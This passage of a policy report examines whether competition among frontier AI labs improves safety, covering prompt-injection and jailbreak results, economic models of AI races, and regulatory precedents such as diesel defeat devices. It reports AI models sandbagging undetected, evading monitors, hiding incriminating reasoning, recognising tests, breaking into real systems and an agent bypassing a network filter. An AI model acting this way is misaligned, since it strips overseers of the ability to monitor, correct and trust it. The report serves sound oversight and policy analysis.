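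OpenAI's results are less consistent. On the shared benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks made directly in the chat much better than attacks that came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to prompt injection, but gives no figures.

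Resistance to misuse has also improved, although much of the harm from misuse falls on third parties. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions, than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds that the model cooperates with misuse less than any other model the company tested. On simple harmful requests, it performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Both labs also measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. Customers notice these refusals, so they reward a lab more for blocking only harmful requests than for blocking as many requests as possible.

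Demand has not brought steady progress even on failures that every customer can see. Every lab would like to sell a model that never makes up facts or answers confidently when it is unsure, but none can. Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that it makes up facts slightly more often. It also gave confident answers when it was unsure in a surprising number of cases.

### Results that got worse

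Labs watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A model is more monitorable the better this works. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

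In most of these tests, Astra was told to evade its monitors, so the results show its ability to do so more than its tendency. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra is also easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone. But monitoring is most valuable when a model is trying to hide something, and a lower warning count is less reassuring if the model has become better at avoiding warnings. Apollo Research found that Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, according to Forkast. Bengio and colleagues warn that such behaviour could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

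The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had successfully carried out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments, according to Forkast. Such attacks reach victims through software they already trust.

OpenAI rates Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also found that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. However, a model that oversteps less often can still be more dangerous if each overstep can do much more damage.

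Few customers buy a model because its chain of thought is easy to monitor. They may even prefer a model that is harder to monitor if it works better. If the market rewards developers only for fixing failures that customers notice, we would expect monitorability to decline while resistance to prompt injection improves. However, two results from one company are weak evidence of such a pattern. OpenAI also has its own reasons to care about monitoring. It says that it has worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, and that it now uses significant computing power to monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let Astra use tools.

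### Why the record cannot isolate the effect of competition

To measure what competition contributed, researchers would need similar labs that faced less of it. Backus could compare concrete plants in crowded markets with plants that had few neighbours, but the frontier labs all sell in much the same market. In that market, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as vulnerable to prompt injection as Claude Opus 5. Competitive pressure alone can't explain such a large difference, so the labs' priorities and skills must matter too.

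The tests behind the published results also change, and labs choose which ones to report. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave separate results for each setting, while other developers' cards did not. Labs have more reason to publish good results than bad ones, so the public record may make all of them look safer than they are. But when several labs publish comparable figures, customers can compare them before buying, and a kind of safety they once had to take on trust begins to affect sales.

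Other things changed at the same time. New laws took effect, government institutes helped design tests, and labs hired people who wanted to prevent harm whether or not it was profitable. Models also became more capable, which may have made some safety problems easier to solve and others harder. Competition to release the best model may have contributed to the setbacks as well as the progress. If so, looking only at the improvements would overstate how much competition helps.

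The effect of customer demand is also hard to separate from the effect of how easily a problem can be measured. A tester can tell within minutes whether an agent followed an attacker's instructions, but nobody can score a model's hidden intentions in the same way. Progress on prompt injection could therefore be due as much to quick, clear test results as to paying customers. Labs have also made progress on misuse, a good deal of which testers can measure, even though much of the harm falls on outsiders. Fear of scandal and regulation may explain some of that progress, but it still suggests that a good test can sometimes partly substitute for customer demand.

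## What a race between labs does to safety research

A quick, clear test can help labs make progress on a safety problem, even one that doesn't harm customers. Problems without such a test need research, and research needs time, staff and computing power, which labs also want for building more capable models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about the United States and China, argues that a race would probably shorten the time left for alignment work and divert resources from safety research. The race would also make it harder for the rivals to cooperate on that research.

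Economists have built several models of such a race. The models show which assumptions the argument depends on, but none of them estimates how real labs behave.

### Trading safety for speed

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, AI developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and each has a reason to sacrifice more because finishing first is valuable.

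Suppose two evenly matched labs each have 100 researchers, 30 of whom work on safety. If one lab moves 20 of them to capability research, its chance of finishing first might rise from 50 to 65 per cent. If the other lab does the same, each is back at 50 per cent, and the two labs together have 20 safety researchers instead of 60. Both labs can foresee this and still move their researchers, because neither wants to be the only one that kept them on safety.

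The number of labs matters too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. A single lab with all the industry's resources would have no rival to beat. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

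Their model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" with a different kind of model and calculates that the loss to society shrinks only as safety research nears completion.

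Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer among the policies that can help in some circumstances.

### When firms would rather wait for safety

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers choose only once. The economists Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that such a model leaves out whether rivals can watch and respond to each other. Labs do watch each other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for pacing, meaning that labs should develop AI no faster than safety knowledge grows. The leaders of several rival companies voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms.

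In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily pace themselves. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster that would end all profits for both firms can strike, at a rate called the hazard.

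A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they advance at speed g, so their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but they face no hazard. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard of λ, the value of each outcome per pound of current profit is:

Racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

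Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is at least as good when:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead, the paper replaces λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

Suppose α − β is 0.1 and time is measured in years. If g is 0.1, pacing is worthwhile for the firms only if the hazard is at least 0.09, or roughly a 9 per cent chance of disaster a year. If g is 0.9, a hazard of 0.01 is enough. On these assumptions, firms are least willing to wait for a missing safety method when it is furthest away, because keeping level with slow safety progress would mean almost standing still.

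The same cutoff determines whether pacing can be an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own. Below the cutoff, either firm would gain by racing for good, whatever its rival did. Above it, pacing is an equilibrium, but so is racing until the hazard exceeds a second cutoff, (1 − g)α. This one is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without the benefit of a slower rival, so the danger it avoids has to be greater. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, the ranges are:

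| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing is an equilibrium | Both are | Only pacing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hazard below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.27 | Above 0.27 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Above 0.15 |
| 0.9 | Below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Above 0.03 |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, the rival may then pace too, and both stay safe. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety.

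Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before anyone notices. With g at 0.5, a discount rate of 20 per cent and a hazard of 0.06, the paper's formula implies that firms can keep pacing only if they learn of each other's progress within about eight months. At a hazard of 0.08, they can keep pacing with a delay of up to about 26 months, because they have more to lose from a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could help firms learn of each other's progress sooner.

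Distrust can also prevent restraint. *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that suspect their rival might never stop. If trust is low enough, they race until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can't influence g, so the model can't show whether rivalry would produce a missing safety method or draw resources away from safety research. It shows only whether firms would wait for a method that someone else is developing.

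### A race in which safety knowledge takes time

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer to this question by making safety knowledge depend on research and time. Three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At any moment, the hazard is:

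(danger of the current model + danger from the pace of change) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the initial rate adds about 1.03 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Half of this learning comes with time alone. The other half depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, with diminishing returns, so a lab has to quadruple that share to double this half of the learning.

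Slower development gives labs more time to learn before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them for longer to the danger at that level. Slowing down helps only if the first effect is larger.

The total hazard over the whole period is 1.39 for racing labs, which means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it would reduce this total by at least 0.083, while labs acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025, which reflects ordinary impatience. Each racing lab's threshold is higher by 0.005 because it counts only its own third of the extra danger it creates, and by another 0.075 because a head start improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

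The model gives these results:

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

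The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint profits. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so after 69 months they would have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start. Even a research share of 0.06 per cent would then use more computing power than the labs originally had in total, so it would not be a near-total halt.

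These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of competition in the model so that they would choose to, so the first row of the table is not evidence that real labs race this way. The 69 months and the 6 per cent do follow from the model, but they depend on how fast safety knowledge grows, which Gan fitted to another of the forecasters' judgements. When he lowers the danger at full speed to 25 per cent, a common rule still reduces it, to 3.8 per cent, but the gain is much smaller.

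The assumption about safety knowledge also matters most for requirements that no one knows how to meet. If safety research taught labs nothing, delay would only prolong their exposure, and in Gan's model labs would not slow down whether they raced or followed a common rule. Waiting therefore makes sense only if research is expected to produce something useful in the time gained. That is a reasonable expectation for many safety problems, but nobody can yet show that research will produce a way to prove a highly capable model trustworthy.

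### Why a larger safety budget helps less than it seems

Gan also tests a rule that makes every lab devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same share would lower it to 4.1 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that the labs respond by racing faster. More safety knowledge makes each month of delay less valuable to them, so they raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, leaving none for customers. They finish in about 16 months instead of 18. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have been about 46 per cent if the labs had kept capability research at 50 per cent, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement.

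The main reason is that money is a poor substitute for time in this model. Five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, and the labs still have less than a year and a half to use that power. This also limits what the White House Accord could achieve in the model, because its audits might increase safety effort but the accord lets each company choose its own speed.

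The timing of safety research also matters. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a regulator moves computing power from customers to safety at a single lab, whose capability research continues at its original speed. The lab does more safety research, and does more of it early in the takeoff period, which reduces the risk from 75 to 51 per cent. Early research helps because what the lab learns makes every later stage less dangerous. A lab that puts off safety research until a rival is less of a threat loses this advantage.

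### An experiment on falling behind

The models assume that firms calculate their best response, but people often don't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. It analysed the choices of 338 of the participants recruited online in 2024 and 2025.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more straight away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

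Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe over nine rounds would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 7 on average.

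Participants still chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The figure was 64 per cent in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56 per cent in each of the other two. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would help predict their choices, but neither prediction held.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did afterward, and it is fragile. In one of their two fullest statistical models, when both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for a player who was a step behind, a barely significant result (p = 0.048). The result was not significant in the other full model (p = 0.113), which left out each player's first choice. In simpler models that do not separate these situations,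 the estimates point slightly the other way. The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. In the simpler models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

If lagging firms take more risks, this would fit the discouragement effect, in which firms far behind cut back on research. A firm with little hope of catching up through research may still gain ground by dropping a precaution.

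The experiment is modest evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking. It can't show how much difference competition makes, because every participant had a rival. Participants also bore the danger themselves, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on outsiders. And none of them could do research to make fast development safer, so the experiment doesn't test how a race affects the search for safety methods.

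### The case that rivalry helps safety research

There are good reasons to think rivalry can also help. It brings in money from investors and customers, which pays for safety teams. It also gives those teams highly capable models to study, and some failures appear only in such models, as OpenAI found when it tried out a model built for long tasks. A careful lab that stays at the frontier may also set standards that its rivals feel they have to match, an idea often called a "race to the top".

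The funding argument could reverse the result on the number of labs. Suppose a single lab has $10 billion and spends 40 per cent of it on safety, while three rivals attract $10 billion each and spend 20 per cent. Safety's share halves, but total spending on it rises from $4 billion to $6 billion. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources constant when they vary the number of firms, so they would have to let the total grow with rivalry to capture this effect. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

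Gan's model would need a different change, because it makes safety knowledge depend on the share of computing power that labs spend on safety, not the amount. A richer industry therefore learns no faster. Making that knowledge depend on the amount would not necessarily favour racing, though, because labs that take longer to reach each level of capability have more computing power by then.

Fudenberg and Koh would have to let g rise with capability to include the benefit of studying better models. A pause might then slow safety research too, and the threshold would take longer to catch up. Gan's general equations already allow safety research to become more productive as models improve, but his calculations hold its productivity constant.

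This argument is a stronger reason for safety teams to have frontier models than for labs to hurry past them. In Gan's scenario, racing labs cover the second half of the capability range in about three months, and that half contains three quarters of the danger. Their safety teams would have only those three months with the models most worth studying. A lab that slowed down alone would leave its researchers studying older models than those its rivals were building. If all labs slowed down together, every team would have more time to study the best models in existence.

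The models offer some support for leading by example. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a leader that slows down can produce lasting restraint if its rival is willing to follow. The experiment provides weak evidence for this too, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. Slowing down alone helps less in Gan's model. When one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three labs.

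Gan's labs, however, compete only on arrival time, so a reputation for safety can't win them anything. A race to the top would require a prize that also depended on each lab's safety record, and customers or governments able to tell whose record was better. They can already make some comparisons. For example, anyone can see whether a lab has published a safety policy, and the labs' policies have come to share many parts. If a lab discovered how to show that a highly capable model was trustworthy, and others could check the result, the same pressure might spread the method quickly. Until then, a lab can lead its rivals to adopt only precautions it knows how to take.

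## How firms respond to a standard they cannot yet meet

A firm that can't yet meet a requirement has more options than obeying or breaking the law. It can pay for research and hope to find a method. It can ask for more time or lobby for a weaker rule. If it already has a promising idea, it can keep quiet about it so that the regulator doesn't tighten the rule. It can stop selling the product. Or it can build a product that passes the official test but fails in other conditions. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a literature review, calls inventions that help a firm escape a rule "circumventive innovation".

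Of these options, only research can produce the missing method. Its appeal to a firm depends on what rivals are doing and what the firm expects the government to do if nobody complies.

### A game with two firms

The following game was invented for this report, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Two firms sell the same product, and a new rule requires a safety method that neither has. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to spend 10 on research, which succeeds with probability p, independently of the other firm's results. If only one firm succeeds, it gains 30 and its rival loses 40. If both succeed, neither gains on the other. If neither has a method, the government waives the rule and business continues as before.

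A firm that invests alone expects 30p − 10, and its rival expects −40p. If both invest, each expects 30p(1 − p) − 40p(1 − p) − 10. The table shows one firm's expected result. In the last two columns, a ban that costs each firm 60 replaces the waiver.

| | Waiver, p = 0.5 | Waiver, p = 0.1 | Ban, p = 0.5 | Ban, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both invest | −12.5 | −10.9 | −27.5 | −59.5 |
| Only this firm invests | 5 | −7 | −25 | −61 |
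| Only the rival invests | −20 | −4 | −50 | −58 |
| Neither invests | 0 | 0 | −60 | −60 |

With a waiver and an even chance of success, a firm does better by investing whatever its rival does, since 5 is better than 0 and −12.5 is better than −20. Both firms therefore invest, and each expects to lose 12.5. If neither had invested, they would have lost nothing, so they would gain by agreeing not to look for the method. The public would lose by such an agreement, because two searches have a 75 per cent chance of finding a method. (The American government suspected car makers of something similar when they pooled their research on emission controls.)

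When the chance of success is one in ten, neither firm invests in research. Each has little to fear from its rival, which probably won't succeed either. A firm whose rival isn't investing will pay for research only if the chance of success is above one in three.

The ban lowers that cutoff to one in nine, because a firm that does nothing now faces a certain loss of 60. The firms also no longer want to agree not to search, at least if they believe that the government would ban them both. But at one in ten they still don't invest, even though the government then closes the industry. A bigger loss would lower the cutoff further, to 10/(30 + L) for a loss of L, but a firm can't lose more than it has. The loss would have to be 970, or 97 times the cost of the research, to make a one-in-a-hundred chance worth paying for.

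The ban can make firms search for a method without ensuring that they find one. If each firm's chance of success, p, is one in eight, both invest, and 77 per cent of the time both fail. Assuming that firms know p is also generous, because when nobody knows whether research can find a method, they have to guess it.

### Waiting for the government to give way

If both firms fail, the government has to carry out a threat it may prefer to drop. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, studies this problem using American fuel-economy rules. In 1975 Congress set standards for cars from 1978 onward. Car makers asked for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only as the affected model years began. By then it was too late to improve the engineering of those cars, so without relief the companies would have had to restrict which cars they sold.

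In Kleit's model, a firm can improve its product early or make more expensive changes at the last minute. It doesn't know whether the president is able to overrule the agency and relax the standard. If P is the probability of relief, and a and b measure the cost of early and late improvements, his formulas imply that in the final round the firm makes this fraction of the early investment that would be best for society:

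k = (1 − P)(a + b) / (a + b(1 − P))

Some doubt about enforcement is tolerable. Suppose late changes cost three times as much as early ones. A firm that sees a 50 per cent chance of relief from the standard still makes 80 per cent of the ideal investment. That share falls to 31 per cent if the chance of relief is 90 per cent, and to zero if relief is certain.

If a president grants relief once, the firm sees that he can and won't invest early next time. This gives him a reason to refuse even when granting relief would be better in the short run. The rule is more believable when the president is too weak to overrule the agency.

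Kleit's firms can always comply in the end, at a price, but if a firm has no method of complying, refusing it relief means stopping its sales. The American truck maker Navistar came close to this position. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a 95 per cent cut in nitrogen oxides from heavy diesel engines by 2010. Siros (2012), in *D.C. Circuit Vacates U.S. EPA Interim Final NOx Rule*, explains that most manufacturers developed selective catalytic reduction, which treats the exhaust, while one relied on recirculating exhaust gas and couldn't meet the limit. Navistar was that manufacturer, and in October 2011 it told the EPA that without relief it would have to stop making its heaviest trucks and their engines, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Court Rules for Navistar Competitors in Clean Air Case*. Three months later the agency let it pay up to about $1,900 per engine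 instead of complying.

Navistar's competitors sued, and in June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement. Justia's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC, et al. v. EPA* (2013) reports that they also won a challenge to a further penalty rule, because the EPA had not given adequate notice of a change. They also challenged the four certificates that let Navistar sell the engines, but FindLaw reports that the court found they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

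The case supports one of the four conditions for competition to work, that failure has a credible consequence. Manufacturers that had developed a working method had a commercial reason to stop the government from excusing Navistar, which hadn't. If every manufacturer had chosen Navistar's approach, none would have had a reason to sue.

### Holding back progress

Firms can also influence a rule through what they choose to invent. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, models a technology-forcing standard that the regulator can later change. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises Yao's finding that an industry that decides jointly on its research has a reason to do too little if the regulator doesn't know how much it could invent. The industry can then point to its poor progress to argue for a weaker standard.

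Puller adds rivalry. In his model, the regulator announces a standard and firms do research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator then looks at the results and revises the standard, and the firms compete for customers. A firm that makes compliance cheaper invites a stricter standard, which raises its own costs. Economists call this the ratchet effect. But the stricter standard also raises its rivals' costs, and if they lack the new technology, it may hurt them more. The firm does research up to the point where:

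lower compliance costs + gain from rivals' higher costs = loss from a stricter standard + loss from ideas that leak to rivals + cost of research

All five terms refer to the effect of a little more research. Puller's numerical example shows how much difference a rival can make:

| | Research | Harm per unit of output that the standard removes | Share of possible gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
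| One firm, fixed standard | 0.12 | 90% | 98% |
| One firm, revisable standard | 0 | 77% | 83% |
| Two firms, fixed standard | 0.10 | 98% | 100% |
| Two firms, revisable standard | 0.08 | 97% | 99% |

A monopolist facing a regulator who can change the standard does no research. With two firms, neither can safely avoid research, because the other might innovate and lead the regulator to tighten the standard. In some cases where one firm has moderately higher compliance costs, a revisable standard produces more innovation than a fixed one.

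Some firms have used innovation this way. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. The oil company Unocal showed Californian regulators that cleaner petrol could be fairly cheap, without mentioning that it was patenting the formula. Courts later let it collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

The result depends on the inventor keeping the advantage. In Puller's example, both firms stop doing research when 80 per cent or more of one firm's new technology leaks to the other. A method that makes AI safer for the public would ideally spread to every lab at once, but that could weaken the incentive to invent it. Because the EU's AI Act ties evaluations to the state of the art, a lab that invents a better evaluation could make its own duties stricter. It would gain only if its rivals found the evaluation harder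 to pass or more expensive to run than it did.

Puller's model can't be used to tell whether rivalry would produce a method for meeting a standard when no one has one yet, because his firms can meet any standard if they spend enough, and a given amount of research always produces the same result. The incentive to hurt rivals could encourage firms to search for a method they might not find, but the two-firm game suggests that this incentive would be weak when the chance of success is small.

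### Passing the test without meeting its purpose

The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports that seven manufacturers with 95 per cent of the American heavy diesel engine market settled charges of cheating on a pollution test. They had allegedly sold 1.3 million engines with "defeat devices", software that kept emissions within the limit during the official 20-minute test but turned off the controls in normal highway driving. Nitrogen oxide emissions then rose to as much as three times the limit.

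Heavy Duty Trucking explains that the test simulated stop-and-go city driving, but the engines switched to a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds. Truck owners saved on fuel, while other people breathed the exhaust. Fire Engineering's *Diesel engine manufacturers settle federal lawsuit over emission controls* notes that the companies denied wrongdoing.

The civil penalty of $83.4 million was about $64 per engine. Including the cost of cleaner engines, repairs and environmental projects, the settlement was about $800 per engine. Navistar's rivals later went to court over an arrangement under which Navistar paid up to $1,900 per engine for openly failing to meet the standard.

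The settlement also required the companies to pass additional tests and meet the 2004 emission limits by October 2002, 15 months early. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked a federal court for a delay. EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement* records that the court refused on 5 September 2002, less than four weeks before the deadline.

Volkswagen's cheating started with an engineering problem. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits. The Department of Justice says that those involved realised they couldn't make one that both met the nitrogen oxide limit and attracted enough customers, so they turned to a defeat device. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty & Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States. The penalties came to about $7,300 per vehicle.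 Buyer demand was part of the problem, because an engine that met the limit but sold badly was no use to Volkswagen.

Firms can also game tests while making real improvements. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, finds that an EU emission standard missed its target, although European car makers cut their official emission ratings by 14 per cent after the EU introduced it. They did so partly by adopting new technology and partly by gaming the tests.

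Some firms have even agreed to limit their use of a technology that could meet a standard. Europe announced a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars in 2007, and large cars could meet it with selective catalytic reduction, the technology most American truck makers chose. It requires a tank of fluid that takes up boot space. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to restrict the technology's effectiveness. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the companies agreed to limit tank size. The average tank in the paper's data held 16 litres, 13 litres less than compliance required.

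The study estimates that acting together reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69–345 million, because they would share the blame and the damage to their reputations, none could easily report the others, and a small tank looked less suspicious when competitors' tanks were small too. The researchers could not settle whether the companies would have complied without the agreement, because their two ways of estimating it gave different answers.

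In the two-firm game, a ban makes it unprofitable for the firms to agree not to compete. But they may still profit from an agreement if it puts so many jobs at stake that the government becomes less willing to punish anyone.

In all these cases, someone could eventually measure exhaust emissions on the road. The American diesel scandal came to light after the EPA tested one company's engine. There is no accepted equivalent of the road test for a highly capable AI model.

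### When rivals' tests help enforcement

Firms often know better than regulators where a competitor is likely to have cut corners. In 2002 Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, reportedly after a tip from a rival, and Sony missed out on $110 million in revenue. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) uses this case to introduce a model in which firms test one another's products and report violations.

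Rivals can do this cheaply because they already have laboratories and staff for testing their own products. A regulator might have to spend as much as $200,000 to check one personal computer for six banned substances, but it can cheaply confirm a report if the rival has specified exactly where to look. False reports are illegal and easy to dismiss.

More testing by the regulator doesn't always increase compliance. A small amount replaces some of the tests that rivals would have done, so the chance of detecting a violation and the firms' efforts to comply stay the same. A large amount stops rivals from testing at all and can reduce compliance. This result assumes that the regulator's testing is fixed in advance and that every violation a rival finds leads to a ban.

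Testing by rivals works best when an industry has a moderate number of firms with strong brands and good products, and when the standard benefits customers. Rivals gain little by removing firms with poor products from the market, so those firms escape testing and don't try to comply. If the standard does little for consumers, as with many environmental rules, relying on rivals also encourages firms with poor products to enter the market.

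This approach suits frontier AI, where there are a few strong competitors. For example, one lab can buy access to another's model, find a way to make it help with a cyberattack, and give the regulator the exact steps. The approach could work for prompt injection and misuse, although much of the benefit of preventing misuse goes to people who aren't customers.

It would work much less well for a model's goals or for what happens during training. A competitor can't see most of a lab's internal records, and it has no test that would show the regulator that a model is untrustworthy. Even with such a test, the competitor's own model might fail too. The German car makers' agreement shows why a competitor in that position might prefer to say nothing.

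### What AI labs did in 2026

In 2026, no binding law clearly required labs to use a method that no one yet knew, so labs had largely set their hardest requirements themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published plan for managing severe risks, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge and relies on published Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

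Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under a new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this exception is that a lab that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals without making the world much safer. Gan's model only partly supports this argument, because in the model a lab that slows down alone still reduces the risk somewhat.

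Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). One criticism is that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Frontier labs are also fairly evenly matched, so a lab will seldom have the significant lead that would oblige it to stop. The company relaxed its own rule, whereas in the two-firm game the government waives the rule when nobody can comply.

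Anthropic paused some work after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it halted external cyber evaluations and stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused training more than once. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

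On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links the pause to earlier incidents involving American government websites. OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

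Days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

OpenAI can fairly present these decisions as evidence that it acts on bad results even when that is expensive. It gave up sales by shelving a finished model, which we would not expect if every lab in the race simply released whatever it had. A critic can reply that the training pauses followed incidents instead of preventing them, and that OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to continue. Both readings fit the facts. The pauses gave OpenAI time to improve its containment and monitoring, for which partial methods exist.

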